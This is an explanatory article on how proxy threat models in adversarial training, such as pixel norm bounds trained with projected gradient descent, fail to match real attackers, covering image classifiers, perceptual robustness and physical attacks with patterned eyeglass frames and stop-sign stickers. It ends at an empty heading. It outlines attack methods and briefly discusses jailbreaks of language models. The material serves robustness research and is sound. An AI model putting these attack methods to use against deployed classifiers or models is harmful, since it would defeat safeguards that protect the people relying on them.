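# When proxy threat models in adversarial training fail to match the real adversary

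## What a threat model is and why adversarial training depends on it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine learning model harder to fool. During training, a search algorithm alters each example to make the model err, and the model then learns from the altered example. Interest in the method grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the field's concern with small alterations to a 2013 result of Szegedy and colleagues. That result showed that altering the pixels of a correctly labeled picture, so slightly that a person typically sees no difference, can make a state-of-the-art classifier give it a different label. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

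No algorithm can try everything a human attacker might, so developers must decide before training which changes to an input the algorithm may search over. They usually choose a convenient simplification, such as allowing no pixel to change by more than about 3% of its range. An attacker limited in this way is a proxy threat model, a stand-in for the attacker the developers expect once the system is in use. Whether robustness to the proxy carries over to the expected attacker has varied considerably between applications.

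### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of who moves first. For example, a spammer facing an email filter wants to get an advertisement into people's inboxes. The spammer doesn't have the filter's code, but can send trial messages to a private account and see which ones arrive. The spammer's action space, meaning everything an attacker can submit to the system or change in it, is every message in which the advertisement is still readable. The two sides take turns, with the spammer rewriting the messages that the filter caught and the filter's owner then retraining it on the new ones.

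Each part can vary in ways that make defence easier or harder. An untargeted attack aims for any error, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as classifying a cat as a dog. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. It also matters who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds the model, the attack will produce a fixed distribution of inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. An attacker who moves second can tailor the attack to the finished model, so the defender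 has no fixed distribution to learn.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model should be stated even where security is not a concern, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a developer claims robustness to any change whose L2 norm, its overall length, is at most 1.5. A successful attack of length 1.4 refutes the claim. An attack that respects some other limit may show that the system is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. Success rates also depend on the threat model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing them across threat models, because the success rate of a behaviour planted during training and the damage done by an adversarial patch measure different risks.

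### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

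minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in P of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the expected value over examples (x, y), δ is a change to the input, and P is the perturbation set, which contains the changes the training attacker may make. Training adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low even when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every example.

This formula specifies all four parts of a threat model. The loss sets the attacker's goal, which is usually to cause any error at all. P is the attacker's action space. The search for the worst δ uses the model's own parameters, so the attacker effectively has white-box knowledge. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second, knowing the parameters. A developer who runs adversarial training has therefore chosen a threat model, even if only implicitly.

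For images, P is usually a norm bound, which limits the size of the change. An L-infinity bound of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε; an L2 bound limits the overall length of the change. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes two uses for such limits. They can describe what a real attacker cannot do, such as make a large change without anyone noticing, and they can provide a common standard for comparing defences. A limit can work well as a standard for comparison even if it does not describe a real attacker's constraints.

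Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). With an L-infinity bound, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
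3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever the total change to a pixel now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The training procedure then updates the parameters on the altered input and moves to the next one. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a bound of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same type after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures it labelled correctly, was 45.8% against a 20-step version of the attack. Robustness was easier to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A one-step attack cut the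 accuracy of an ordinary network from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% against the hardest version of PGD they tried.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that training with N search steps takes roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training, which is one reason to keep P simple. Another is that a simple P makes Step 4 easier. A computer can easily cut a number back to ε, but nobody has a formula that takes a badly distorted video and returns the nearest version an audience would still want to watch.

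### Where the stand-in and the real attacker part ways

The real attack set, A, contains the changes that attackers of the deployed system can and would make. Adversarial training keeps the worst loss over the proxy set P low, but the developer cares about the worst loss over A. If P contains everything in A, the worst loss over A cannot exceed the worst loss over P, so robustness carries over. If A contains everything in P and more, a model that fails on P must also fail on A, but doing well on P does not guarantee doing well on the rest of A. If the sets only partly overlap, the worst loss over one does not bound the worst loss over the other.

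One fault is a gap, where some attacks in A lie outside P. The model is not trained on these attacks, so any robustness it has to them is a by-product of training on P.

Training can also waste effort on members of P that no attacker would use. Even the familiar norm bound for CIFAR-10 includes some. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and examined the 2,629 attacked pictures (out of 10,000) that it misclassified. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them. By the study's criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer showed the labelled object, and in 39% of those the classifier and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. A classifier that correctly identifies what an altered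 picture now shows has not been fooled, but the benchmark still counts its answer as an error. The panel was tiny and came from the research team, so the exact share is uncertain. Preliminary results suggested that attacks during training create such pictures too, in which case the model is trained to give them labels that no longer fit.

If training searches P too weakly, the model can fall to an attack that training never produced, even when P matches A perfectly. From the outside, this failure can look like a gap between P and A. Wong and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same bound of 8/255 and tested all of them with 50-step PGD. A classifier trained only on one-step attacks that started from the unaltered picture scored 85.18% on clean pictures and 0.00% under attack. Starting the single step from a random point raised the score under attack to 44.01%, and training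 with seven-step PGD raised it to 50.69%. The perturbation set was the same throughout, so a mismatch between P and A cannot explain the differences.

The same fault can make a test unreliable, because a search that misses the worst member of P gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) warns that such a bound may give a false sense of security. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used gradient-free search to reduce the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero. A defence has to survive a competent search of P before it makes sense to ask whether P matches the real adversary.

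### Two classifiers that one test cannot tell apart

A small example shows how a gap can stay hidden. An input has ten features, all equal to 1. A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and it labels the input correctly if the score is above zero. Classifier 1 gives one feature a weight of 1 and the other nine a weight of 0. Classifier 2 gives all ten features a weight of 0.1. Both classifiers give the input a score of 1.

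| Attack | Score of classifier 1 | Score of classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Lower every feature by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lower the most heavily weighted feature by 4 | −3 | 0.6 |

The worst attack within an L-infinity bound of 0.3 changes every feature and lowers both classifiers' scores by 0.3. Raising the bound does not distinguish the classifiers, because both scores reach zero at a shift of 1. A developer whose P is the L-infinity bound therefore has no reason to prefer either classifier. But an attacker who can change only one feature, but can change it a lot, needs a shift of just over 1 to defeat classifier 1 and just over 10 to defeat classifier 2.

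In general, an L-infinity attack of size ε lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum is 1 for both classifiers in the table. A one-feature attack of size s lowers the score by s times the largest absolute weight, which is 1 for classifier 1 and 0.1 for classifier 2. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) explains that for linear classifiers like these, under mild assumptions, training against the worst bounded change is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and that the form of the penalty depends on the attacker. An L-infinity attacker calls for a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero and so leads towards classifier 1. An attacker with a limited total budget, who does best to spend it on a few features,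 calls for a penalty on the largest absolute weight, which evens the weights out and leads towards classifier 2. Training against the wrong proxy can therefore steer the model towards the weights most vulnerable to the real attack.

Demontis and colleagues tested the principle on spam and malicious PDF files. The realistic attacker changes few features in both cases. A spammer swaps a few words, and a malware author adds keywords to a file because removing them might break it. The classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most gradually as the number of changes grew. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports a related result for linear classifiers, where removing more weights tended to increase robustness to L-infinity attacks but left robustness to L2 attacks about the same or slightly lower.

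### The rules that over fifty papers shared

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the threat models in published defences matched anything attackers do. They sorted action spaces into five types, according to whether the attacker has to start from a given input and what they have to preserve.

| Action space | Starting point | Constraint on the attacker | Example in Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
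| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random draw from the data | A person must be unable to detect any change | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random draw from the data | The content must survive | Pirated pay-per-view streams |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input must seem genuine to a person | A disguise that has to pass both a camera and a guard |
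| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input must carry a payload | Email spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pay-per-view case shows how far a real action space can be from a norm bound. A pirate wants to stream a boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted original. The pirate has to keep the match watchable but doesn't need to hide the alteration, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping, a large added border, or a recording of a television screen. Pirates do use such tricks, and each one changes the pixel values by a huge amount.

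Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent defence papers that followed the same rules: the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it by up to some norm bound. The nearest of the five action spaces is indistinguishable perturbation, but they found no compelling example of a product, service or system to which it applies. Even this space matches the rules only loosely, because shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but, for most images, is a large change in any of the usual norms. The scenarios that the papers offered as motivation were also unconvincing. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of making a small change to its appearance.

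They also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. An attack that changed only background pixels, by any amount, left every digit easy to read and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. Neither result refutes the original robustness claim, which covers only changes within the L-infinity limit.

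They also complained that many of these defences raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, so an attacker who submits normal examples until one goes wrong would do better against the defended model than the undefended one. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them, and that a developer should weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy by estimating how often attackers will turn up. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a model with a form of adversarial training beat an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's way of describing the trade-off seems better, though it still relies on the assumed type of attacker being the right one.

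### Replies

Gilmer and colleagues criticized papers that claimed a security benefit, but they accept that small perturbations are worth studying for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues list two such reasons: to measure the distance between machine and human perception, and to learn about rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

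A second answer does concern security. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they argue that a model without the first almost certainly lacks the second. In the notation above, if P lies inside A, any failure on P is also a failure on A. The essay *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) calls small-perturbation examples a proof of concept and argues that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making obvious mistakes. Nicholas Carlini makes a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, about a well-known attack that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole. Nobody is going to use this attack in practice, but it exposes a weakness that machine learning models share.

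This argument is sound where P lies inside A, and it justifies using norm bounds as a test that a model can fail. It doesn't justify using them as a training target, because a model that has learned to pass the test may be no more robust to the rest of A. This limit matters because most of the fifty papers were proposing defences.

Ad-blocking is also a counterexample to the claim that no real system fits the standard rules. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and inspect its classifier. The network has a particular advertisement to show, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets past the blocker, and the user should not notice the alteration. These conditions closely match the standard rules, and the attacks misled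 all seven of the visual detectors tested. This example does not justify the rules in papers that gave no example of their own, but it shows that whether a norm bound is realistic depends on the system.

The small problem is also hard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within a norm bound necessary but not sufficient, and regard it as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that language models have made the problem harder by removing the natural bound. A limit on changes to a picture of a cat makes sense because "cat" is no longer the right answer once the picture has changed enough. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The developer wants a refusal however strange the input looks, so there is no natural limit to P. Developers have instead trained on attacks already known to work, or on changes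 to the model's internal numerical state, and Rando and colleagues find that neither approach yields quantifiable security.

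## Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes and tested on other changes

Image classifiers offer the cleanest measurements of how far robustness extends beyond the attack used in training, because a researcher can write each kind of change as a short program, train a classifier against each one, and test every classifier against every change. These programs are only substitutes for real attackers, but if robustness to one digital alteration does not carry over to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to recordings a pirate makes with a video camera.

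### Five kinds of change

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran this experiment on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used five kinds of change. Three limit how much the pixel values can change, as measured by the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The fourth kind alters the numbers that a JPEG file uses to store a compressed picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, warps the picture by moving its pixels slightly. They used each kind at six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all.

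The sizes of different kinds of attack are hard to compare, because nobody can say how much stretching equals a pixel change of 8/255. An elastic attack might reduce accuracy more than an L-infinity attack only because it was larger. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each kind at a wide range of sizes, from ones that barely affected training to ones that greatly reduced accuracy or would confuse a person. They drew only conclusions that held however the sizes were matched.

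Classifiers trained against elastic deformation resisted elastic attacks better than any other classifiers did. Training with large deformations generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks, but it lowered accuracy against all four other kinds of attack. So a developer who strengthens the training attack to gain a margin of safety may be weakening the model against other kinds of attack.

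L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against everything else. This is some evidence that L-infinity, the most popular proxy, was not the best one, even among simple norms.

### Training on several kinds at once

An obvious response is to train against every attack on the list. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, did this by running every attack on each training picture and training on the altered version with the highest loss. They scored the classifiers by union accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every attack on the list. This measures accuracy against an attacker who can choose among those attacks for each picture.

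On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on L-infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them but only 16.4% against L1 attacks. A classifier trained on L1 attacks transferred much better, with 66.2% accuracy against L1 attacks and 53.4% against L-infinity attacks. Training on both gave a union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under both attacks) of 61.1%. If there were no tradeoff between the two kinds of robustness, one classifier could in principle have matched both specialized classifiers and reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, about five points higher.

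Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y. Many weak features are mostly noise, but their averages are shifted towards y by a small amount η.

- An L-infinity attacker with a bound of 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The strong feature hardly changes.
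- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can spend all of it on reversing the strong feature, and leaves the weak ones alone.

An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. A classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two attackers, is therefore at most 50%, no better than random guessing. The linear classifiers of the previous section could be chosen to suit the attacker, but here no classifier of any kind suits both attackers. Real photographs do not have this structure, and the five-point loss on CIFAR-10 suggests a much milder conflict.

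A classifier trained against several kinds of change can also be vulnerable to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L-infinity changes and against small rotations and shifts. Its union accuracy, measured by letting the attacker choose either kind of change for each image, was 65.7%. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller amount of each. On MNIST, the same kind of mixture lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 changes lowered accuracy much less, which is consistent with their proof that such mixtures give the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

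### Gradient masking

The worst results came from MNIST, which is usually considered an easy dataset. Separate networks reached 91.1% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best network trained on all three had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a model still has errors but its gradients no longer point towards them. PGD follows the gradient, so it misses these errors and the model looks robust.

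Tramèr and Boneh traced the effect to the first layer of the network trained on L-infinity attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, the training bound was 0.3, and the network had learned filters that output zero for any pixel below 0.3. Most of a digit's picture is background with value 0. An L-infinity attacker can raise those pixels to 0.3 at most, which doesn't activate the filters, so they are a sound defence against that attacker. But an L2 attacker can raise a few background pixels well past 0.3 and activate the filters. PGD cannot identify which pixels to raise, because the filter's gradient is zero when a pixel is at 0.

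Accuracy against a single attack can be misleading. Against PGD with an L2 bound, the L-infinity network kept 78.1% accuracy, more than the 74.7% of the L2 network, which was trained on that attack. Against the Boundary Attack, which uses the model's decisions but not its gradients, the L-infinity network's accuracy fell to 14.0%, while the L2 network's was 81.7%.

The networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters. Filtering lowers the training loss against L2 attacks without making the network robust to them, and a training procedure that relies on PGD cannot detect this. The perturbation set P was broad enough, but the search over it was too weak. Widening P can make this problem worse because each added kind of change needs a search method that works on it.

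### A distance closer to human sight

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to define P as every change that a person would not notice, instead of lengthening the list. This needs a measure of how different two pictures look. They used an existing one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations of an image network, the numbers its layers compute while processing each picture.

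1. Pass both pictures through the network and record the activations at each layer.
2. At every position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1, so that only their proportions count.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its width times its height, which stops large layers from dominating.
4. Join the results into one long vector φ(x) for each picture. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors:

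d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The perturbation set then contains every picture x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Projecting a picture back onto this bound is hard, so the attack uses a penalty instead. It searches for the x′ that maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L measures how far the classifier is from the right answer. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows outside it, and the full attack adjusts λ until it finds a strong example within the bound. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version that tries fewer values and sometimes oversteps the bound. They call the method perceptual adversarial training.

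The study checked the LPIPS distance against human judgement by showing online workers an original picture and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asking whether the two were the same. It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they were paying attention. The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94) when the distance was computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Because this correlation is between averages for whole attacks, it is weaker evidence about individual pictures, and a search algorithm will look for pictures where the distance and human judgement disagree.

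The team also matched the sizes of different attacks by setting each to a strength that people noticed about equally often. At the medium strength, they tested classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, a spatial distortion and a recolouring. The classifier with perceptual training had not been trained on any of the five.

| Test on ImageNet-100 | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
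|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L-infinity attack | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 attack | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG attack | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial distortion | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Union of the five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

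L-infinity training did well against its own attack but gave almost no protection against an attacker who could choose among five attacks. Perceptual training did about ten points worse against the L-infinity attack and gained far more elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that different kinds of attack that are equally noticeable to people have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 or L-infinity distances. A single perceptual bound of moderate size can therefore cover all five attacks, whereas an L2 bound wide enough to do so would ruin the classifier.

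The result improves on a very low base. At 32.5% accuracy, at least one of five known attacks still defeats the classifier on about two pictures in three, and these attacks act one at a time, not mixed as in Tramèr and Boneh. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is more than 16 points below that of ordinary training. The last row of the table is the most troubling, because the full perceptual attack searches roughly the set of changes that the classifier was trained on and still cuts its accuracy to 2.4%. The classifier has some robustness to the five narrower attacks but almost none of the intended robustness to every unnoticeable change. The changes used in training also exclude anything a person would notice, such as a sticker or patterned eyeglass frames.

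Results on CIFAR-10 raise another doubt. There the team was able to train a classifier directly on all the narrow attacks, and it had a union accuracy of 21.4% and an accuracy of 84.0% on unaltered pictures. The best perceptual training raised union accuracy to 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was 71.6%. A second version, with 82.4% on unaltered pictures, had a union accuracy of 21.9%, about the same as direct training. It still matched direct training without seeing any of the test attacks and in about a quarter of the time, which is a good result for a proxy.

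### Attacks the defender has not seen

Laidlaw and colleagues chose their own five attacks, whereas *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common benchmark, since expanded, that forbids training on the test attacks. Its eight core attacks are image effects with adjustable settings, including snow, wood grain, pixelation, and coloured polygons laid over the image. PGD searches for the settings that do the most damage, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, which is more lenient than union accuracy.

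Norm-bounded training helped only a little. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 1.6% after ordinary training on the full ImageNet, 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training, so L2 was again the better proxy. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about 20 points, from 76.1% to 54.5% with L-infinity training and 56.1% with L2 training.

Some large modern networks did better without any adversarial training. DINOv2, a 2023 model that learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, scored 27.7%, and one version of the ConvNeXt network scored 19.2%. A different network with L-infinity training scored 25.8%, close to DINOv2's average, but the two had different weaknesses. DINOv2 scored 46.2% against the polygons and 14.3% against the JPEG attack, while the L-infinity network scored 8.1% and 52.6%. These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison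 cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. However, ConvNeXt was partly robust to these attacks even though an L-infinity attack reduced its accuracy to zero, which counts against the claim in the previous section that a model which fails the small-perturbation test will almost certainly fail realistic ones too.

On a 100-class version of this benchmark, perceptual training scored 26.2%, only slightly ahead of the best norm-bounded training at 22.6%. In the original experiments, it had led by about 15 points in average accuracy on attacks not used in training. The most likely reason for the smaller lead is that polygons and snowflakes are easy to see, so they fall outside the set of imperceptible changes that perceptual training targets. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised the perceptual score to 29.5%. On CIFAR-10, combining L-infinity training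 with a data augmentation method called PixMix raised one classifier's score from 37.3% to 45.1%.

### When a model ignores too much

Besides leaving out attacks, P can be so wide that it includes changes to what the picture shows, as Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Training then teaches the model to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues described this fault, called excessive invariance, in 2019. In 2020, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that adversarial training can cause it.

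Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture of a 3 and obtained a picture that people read as a 5. If a developer wants robustness to any change of up to 25 pixels, the new picture is within the bound. Training then rewards the classifier for answering "3", and a test of robust accuracy counts "3" as correct.

The same happens with L-infinity bounds. At a bound of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white ink pixel from 1 to 0.6, enough to fade one stroke and draw another. (At 0.5, the attacker could turn nearly any digit into the same grey square.) Another team had published a classifier and proved mathematically that it kept at least 87% accuracy on the test set at a bound of 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this bound, trying to change what they showed, and 40 people then labelled the results.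 The classifier agreed with the people on 12% of them. On 100 pictures altered by an algorithm, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original labels, many of which no longer fit the altered pictures.

Undefended networks did better on this test. When an alteration within a bound of 0.3 had changed the label people gave a picture, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and the L-infinity-trained network never did. These percentages rest on few cases, because the algorithm had changed people's labels for only about a fifth of 100 pictures. But the pattern held across other defences, and agreement with people fell as the training bound grew.

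Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this fault does not show up in ordinary accuracy because the datasets are too tidy. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains so after small changes to each pixel, though it has little to do with what makes an 8. A model can rely on such clues and pass every test drawn from the same dataset. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

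A smaller ε only partly fixes the problem, because a norm doesn't measure whether a change alters the picture's true label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in a goldfinch photograph with a pineapple. Random noise with the same L2 length as that change is almost invisible, so any L2 bound wide enough to allow the noise also allows the pineapple. They also prove that a distance which always ranks pictures with the same true label as closer than pictures with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because a program could use it to label any picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled neighbour. This result also applies to LPIPS, so a developer can improve the proxy but should not expect to perfect it before solving the classification task itself.

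*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces the norm with a threat function, which can rate the same change differently depending on the image, and points out that any choice of function and limit trades stability against correctness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four of the strongest L-infinity-trained ImageNet classifiers and 17 other robust classifiers, and concluded that adversarial robustness does not guarantee that a classifier categorizes images as humans do.

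### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have improved union accuracy, mostly by training on the same norms used in testing. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network for L1 attacks and one for L-infinity attacks, find a path of intermediate networks between them, and build a model that sends each input to a suitable specialist. On ImageNet-100, its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks is about two points higher than that of the best earlier method in their comparison. *S2O* (2026) reports state-of-the-art union accuracy over the same three norms on CIFAR-10, also using a method trained for several norms. These gains cannot be compared with Laidlaw and colleagues' result, because the perceptual classifier was trained on none of its test attacks and was also tested on distortions and recolouring.

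A classifier's score under one norm remains a poor guide to its performance under others. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between leading CIFAR-10 classifiers' single-norm scores and their worst results across several norms. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from one independent researcher's testing tool, but it is consistent with the older experiments. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

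*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) updates a model as new attacks appear, with a penalty intended to preserve its robustness to the old ones. The paper places this approach between most training methods, which assume that the developer knows every attack in advance, and work on unforeseen attacks, which assumes that the developer knows none of them. The approach does not seek a single P that covers every attack. The model stays exposed to each new kind of attack until somebody notices it and retrains the model, and Talluri notes that the method guarantees nothing against kinds the model has not yet been trained on.

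## Face recognition and road signs attacked with physical objects

A person standing in front of a camera can put on a pair of glasses but cannot make small changes to every pixel of the picture. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) asked whether training against small changes to the whole picture helps against attacks that use objects.

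### Glasses and stickers

Sharif and colleagues devised the first attack in 2016, in which the attacker wears an eyeglass frame with a coloured pattern that makes a face recognition system misidentify the wearer. Wu and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten people, using a few hundred photographs of each. Their attacker had white-box access to the network and up to 300 steps to search for the most damaging pattern, but could change only the pixels inside the frame, which made up 6.5% of the picture.

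The second attack, which Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, puts a few small stickers on a stop sign, where most people would take them for vandalism. The test used 40 photographs of stop signs and a network that distinguishes 16 kinds of sign.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences, PGD training with an L-infinity bound and randomized smoothing. The PGD training included a curriculum version that starts with a bound of 4 and doubles it in stages up to 32. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input (here 1,000), classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A change that is small compared with the noise has little effect on the result, so smoothing suits L2 attacks best.

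Neither PGD training nor smoothing did well. The most robust PGD-trained face model scored under 40% against strong frame attacks and under 70% on unaltered photographs, where the undefended network scored 98.9%. Smoothing scored below 20% on faces even against fairly weak attacks, and often close to zero against strong ones. Against the strongest sticker attack on stop signs, accuracy was 25% for an undefended network, 42.5% for the best PGD-trained network and 62.5% for smoothing.

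### How far a frame lies outside the norm bound

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A frame covering 6.5% of the picture lets the attacker change about 9,800 of them. Suppose the attacker changes each of those by 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table compares this change with the largest one that an L-infinity bound of 8 allows.

| | Frame | Largest change within the bound |
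|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed | about 9,800 | 150,528 |
| Largest single change | 100 | 8 |
| L2 length | 100 × √9,784 ≈ 9,900 | 8 × √150,528 ≈ 3,100 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | about 980,000 | about 1,200,000 |

The frame's perturbation has more than three times the Euclidean length of any that PGD training produces at this bound, and its largest single change is over twelve times the limit. The sums in the last row are similar, however, and the main difference is that the frame concentrates its changes in a small area. For the linear classifiers in the first section, training against thinly spread changes favoured models that rely on a few features, and those models are the easiest to defeat with a concentrated attack.

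The bound would have to be 100 to contain this frame. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training made no progress at a bound of 16, and that a model trained with the curriculum version at 32 misread over 90% of unaltered stop signs. The mismatch for smoothing is even larger. They tested it against attacks with an L2 length of up to 3, apparently with pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, the frame's length is about 39.

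### Weak training or the wrong attacker

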